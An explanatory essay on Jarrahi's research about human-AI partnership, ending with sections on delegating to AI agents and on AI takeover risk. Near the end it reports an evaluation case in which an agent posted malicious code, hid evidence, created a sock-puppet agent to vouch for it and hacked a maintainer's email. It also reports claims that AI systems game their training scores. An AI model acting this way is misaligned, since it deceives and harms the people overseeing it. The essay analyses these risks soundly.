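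Researchers could test Jarrahi's division of labor fairly directly for complexity and uncertainty by giving AI the analysis and people the judgment calls, then comparing the results with those of each working alone. Equivocality is harder to test, because the owners who disagree about the two investors also disagree about what would count as a good result.

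## Generative AI, the horse comparison and AI agents

In 2018 Jarrahi divided decisions according to what people and AI could each already do. From 2022 he wrote more about how each could improve the other. He set out the idea with Gemma Newlands and Christoph Lutz, a researcher at BI Norwegian Business School, in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intelligence and Hybrid Intelligence Based on Mutual Augmentation* (2022). In mutual augmentation, people improve an AI system ("human-augmented AI") and the system extends what people can do ("augmented human intelligence"). The combination is "hybrid intelligence".

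For example, a customer-service worker might correct the replies a program drafts, and the program might learn from her corrections. It might also remind her of a refund rule she had forgotten. As both improve, together they may handle complaints that neither would have handled well alone.

The three also wanted to clarify what AI is, because they saw little agreement about it and thought the confusion made the term easy to misuse. They compared AI with human intelligence, including the tacit knowledge of each, or know-how that is hard to put into words. They distinguished AI that goes beyond human intelligence from AI that remains tied to it.

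Mutual augmentation creates a difficulty for Jarrahi's division of labor. The customer-service worker's corrections contain some of her tacit knowledge, so each one may make her slightly less necessary. Her part of the job could shrink even if the partnership works as he and his co-authors describe.

### Knowledge work and ChatGPT

In a 2023 *Business Horizons* article with David Askay, Ali Eshraghi and Preston Smith, Jarrahi applied the idea of partnership to his old subject, how organizations use what their people know. They considered how AI could help a firm create, store, retrieve, share and apply knowledge. The consultants in his dissertation had searched document repositories for written knowledge and asked around for the rest. AI can clearly help with the first kind of search, and it can help with the second by suggesting whom to ask, but the colleague still has to be willing to explain.

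The same year, he wrote about skills in *Harvard Business Review* with Kelly Monahan, who studies the future of work, and Paul Leonardi, who studies technology in organizations. According to UNC SILS, Jarrahi and his research partners have listed five abilities they consider unique to people: emotional intelligence, creativity, and holistic, critical and ethical thinking. That list is a prediction about what AI will be unable to do. They have also listed skills people need to work with AI, such as AI literacy, handling data and communicating with algorithms. This second list extends the "algorithmic competencies" of his research on freelancers, and it should stay useful however good AI becomes.

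He also began asking knowledge workers to keep digital diaries of how they used ChatGPT on the job and the problems and opportunities they met. His team interviewed them afterwards. LaFaro reported the early findings in February 2024. Many participants used ChatGPT to proofread, come up with ideas or pull together basic information. Lawyers used it too, and programmers had it write simple code. Participants constantly had to check the results, and someone who knew the work had to fit each piece of text or code into a larger process. Jarrahi found much the same when he used ChatGPT to organize his own writing, since it sometimes deleted important points or added nonsense.

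These findings describe early habits with much weaker AI, but people still have reason to check its work. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none met the group's standard for employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities. But that standard is much higher than the one for writing basic code, so a model can fall short of it and still do much of what Jarrahi's participants did in early 2024.

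Checking AI results also depends on people staying alert. Jarrahi told UNC SILS that managers may trust these results too much without knowing what data went into them, a problem called automation bias. He compared it to crashes in automated cars whose drivers have stopped paying attention. He expected AI to invent facts less often over time but considered the problem inherent in these systems. He advised firms to map their work processes and decide whether a person or an AI system should do each task.

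### Competing and cooperating

Jarrahi told LaFaro that people should both compete and cooperate with AI, an approach he called "coopetition", while remembering that it "is not our friend". Later research on writers provides a way to examine this idea.

Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 people in the United States who write for a living. They used separate scales to measure how much each writer saw AI as a collaborator and as a rival, so a writer could score high on both. They also asked about productivity, job satisfaction, changes the writers had made to their own jobs, and how much effort the writers put into their skills compared with before they used AI.

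Writers who saw AI mainly as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but their answers about skills were consistent with long-term decline. Those who saw it mainly as a rival put more effort into maintaining their skills and reported more strain and less satisfaction. Writers who scored high on both views reported high productivity and high effort on skills, but they were less satisfied than writers who collaborated with AI and felt little rivalry.

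This supports Jarrahi's advice better than a simple message of partnership would. A sense of rivalry may give workers a reason to keep practicing the judgment he feared in 2019 that they would lose. But Varanasi and colleagues surveyed the writers only once, so they can't tell whether rivalry leads people to practice or people who already care about their craft are quicker to see AI as a rival. The writers also rated their own effort and productivity, and nobody tested how well they wrote.

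Varanasi and colleagues divided the writers into four groups partly for theoretical reasons. Their statistical method grouped people by the similarity of their answers, and three groups fitted slightly better than four. They chose four to cover every combination of high and low rivalry and collaboration. The separate results for rivalry and collaboration don't depend on that choice.

### AI as a horse

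In early 2024 Jarrahi told LaFaro that AI was like a powerful horse, which people had to tame before riding and which would throw them if they stopped paying attention. That December he developed the comparison with Stanley Ahalt, a UNC colleague who is now the dean of his school, in *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions* (Jarrahi and Ahalt, 2024). They objected to the Turing test, which judges a machine by how well it imitates a person. A horse is useful to a rider because their abilities differ. The horse runs faster and sees clearly along the horizon, while the rider has sharper focus and can plan a route.

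Jarrahi and Ahalt thought trust came largely from predictability. A rider learns how her horse behaves and why, so she can anticipate its behavior and retrain it when something goes wrong. They thought AI should likewise behave consistently and let users partly understand how it reaches decisions. General systems such as ChatGPT did poorly on both counts, and Jarrahi and Ahalt suggested that users might place more trust in models trained on good data from a single field.

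They distinguished taming from habituation. Taming reduces the harm a powerful animal or system can do. For AI, this means addressing problems such as biased algorithms and threats to privacy before relying on it. Habituation adapts that power to a particular setting. A horse has to get used to human surroundings, and an AI system that did well in a laboratory has to work within a hospital's routines and handle the conflicting demands of its staff.

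The horse and rider then continue to adapt to each other. The rider signals with her hands, legs and seat, and she can tell from the horse's reactions, including the position of its ears, whether it has understood. Jarrahi and Ahalt wanted AI to learn from its users in a similar way and to give them feedback on how to use it better. The comparison restates the 2022 idea of mutual augmentation in more familiar terms.

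A good rider also gives the horse some freedom, because it may sense a danger she has missed. By analogy, AI should be able to warn people, suggest alternatives and learn by trial and error. Jarrahi and Ahalt compared the limits on its autonomy to the reins. People, including people who never use the system, set the direction, keep watch and bear the final responsibility.

The comparison gives managers sensible advice, especially about introducing AI slowly. Jarrahi and Ahalt noted that rushing a horse into a task it isn't ready for can spoil its later performance, and they contrasted trainers' patience with firms' automation for quick savings. They also pointed to show jumpers, which far outperform wild horses, but an analogy can't establish that people and AI do better together. Experiments have found that human-AI teams do worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working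 alone.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

Engines replaced most working horses because tractors and trucks did the same work more cheaply. The horses were as capable as before and still worked well with their drivers. Trust and years of mutual adaptation therefore don't protect a partner when something else can take over its role.

Jarrahi and Ahalt compare AI to a horse and the person to its rider, whose role is secure. Economists have often compared workers to horses instead. In the early 1980s, Wassily Leontief warned that machines could reduce the need for human labor as tractors had reduced the need for horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee took up the question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2015 and thought people had better prospects, partly because people, unlike horses, can vote and own capital. Their answer leaves open whether an employer will still want a particular person's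 work.

Jarrahi and Ahalt could fairly reply that they were describing how to work with AI, not forecasting employment. That would defend most of their advice, but not their broader claim that AI should complement people rather than replace them, because the history of horses shows partners being replaced as well as partners working well together. Employers usually decide whether AI complements or replaces people, and the comparison leaves them out because it includes only a rider and a horse.

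The comparison also assumes that the rider remains the better planner. Training improves a horse within limits that have changed little over the centuries, and no horse learns to plan the journey, whereas AI has no such settled limits. Jarrahi and Ahalt expected AI systems to learn and to surprise their users, and they called for continuing supervision. But a rider can control a much stronger animal because she plans better than it does. If AI became better at planning than its users, supervising it would no longer ensure that they were in control.

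### Delegating to AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps with limited supervision, so its user has to decide how much to leave to it. Jarrahi and Paavo Ritala, a management scholar at LUT University in Finland, examined this problem in a 2025 article in *California Management Review*, using the principal-agent problem from economics. In that problem, a "principal" delegates a task to an "agent" but can't fully observe or direct what the agent does.

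In a standard example, shareholders are the principal and the chief executive they hire is the agent. She knows more about the company than they do, and she may care more about expanding it than about increasing its profit. They can monitor her, require approval for some decisions, or pay her partly in shares so that she gains when they do. Algorithmic management applies many of these controls to employees. An employee who uses an AI agent may become the principal, who has to direct and check the software.

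Some of the usual remedies apply to AI agents better than others. A firm can log an agent's actions and restrict its access to files and accounts, but it can't offer the agent shares. The developer's training largely determines what the agent tends to pursue, and the firm using it may know little about that training. Jarrahi and his co-authors noted in 2021 that firms that rent their management algorithms have a similar problem.

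In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Holmström (2026) cited Jarrahi and Ritala in defining agentic AI and proposed that firms keep a written "delegation contract" for each process in which an AI agent can act. The contract specifies what the agent may do, what evidence it needs, when it must stop and ask a person, and when the firm must review the arrangement.

Holmström's example is an agent that answers customers' billing questions. At the lowest level of autonomy, it drafts replies and a person sends them. At the next level, it sends a standard message about an invoice by itself, but only if the records match and there is nothing unusual, such as a sign of fraud or a claim of hardship. At the highest level, it can also close certain routine cases without prior approval, but it still can't waive a charge. Each step up requires a new decision, because an agent that summarizes accounts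 well may handle the next task badly.

This is more precise than the advice to give a horse some freedom and keep hold of the reins. Holmström's contracts also require a new review after a model update. His article proposes these contracts but does not test whether firms that use them make fewer mistakes. He warned that people formally responsible for an agent may do less of the underlying work and become worse at stepping in.

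An agent may also hide what it is doing. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reported an example that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in a lecture that November. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email. Logs and permissions are still useful against such an agent, but a person who relied on its own account of its work would learn very little.

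### Jarrahi's view of AI takeover

In the February 2024 profile, LaFaro contrasted optimists, who think AI will one day run the world for the better, with pessimists, who think it will escape control and take over. Jarrahi described himself as a realist and called both views "overhyped perspectives". He said that AI could remove drudgery, but that emotional intelligence, creativity and critical thinking remained human. He said that AI would change people's work without replacing them, and that they would have to reinvent themselves. He told UNC SILS that he saw "an evolution, not a revolution", because businesses change more slowly than technology does.

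He also thought there might be an "AI winter", a period when disappointed users lose interest. That has not happened so far, and AI's abilities have grown very quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the "time horizon" of AI models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the AI evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months. The update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

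METR's results are less clear for work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give some support to Jarrahi's claim about critical thinking. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Designing a test takes some creativity as well as judgment, so the results suggest that these abilities aren't unique to people and that the human lead is shrinking.

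The most direct challenge to his view of takeover came from Christiano, who spoke that same month in Toronto at lectures organized by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Christiano had helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano saw a high risk of takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. By takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would make the important decisions and people could not stop them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%.

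According to Field, Christiano reasons that developers train AI by rewarding it for high scores, which is different from teaching it to want to help people, and that AI systems are learning to game the scoring. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had believed and that nobody knew how to control it. He compared people supervising it to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. That reverses the horse comparison, in which the person is weaker but smarter.

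Jarrahi's reasons for dismissing a takeover don't rebut Christiano's argument, although Christiano's percentages are one expert's judgment and can't prove Jarrahi wrong. An AI system could lack human emotional intelligence and still deceive people or break into their accounts, as the agent in the GitHub case did. Jarrahi was mainly discussing AI's effect on jobs, and evidence about proofreading and office routines is of little use in judging whether people could stop a much more capable system.

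Jarrahi wanted people to treat AI as a powerful animal and keep hold of the reins, and he has never advised them to trust it blindly. In his paper with Ahalt, ten months after the profile, he still expected people to keep final authority, so the paper shows no change in his position by the end of 2024. His article with Ritala the next year addressed part of Christiano's concern, since the principal-agent problem starts from the possibility that an agent's goals differ from those of whoever delegates to it.
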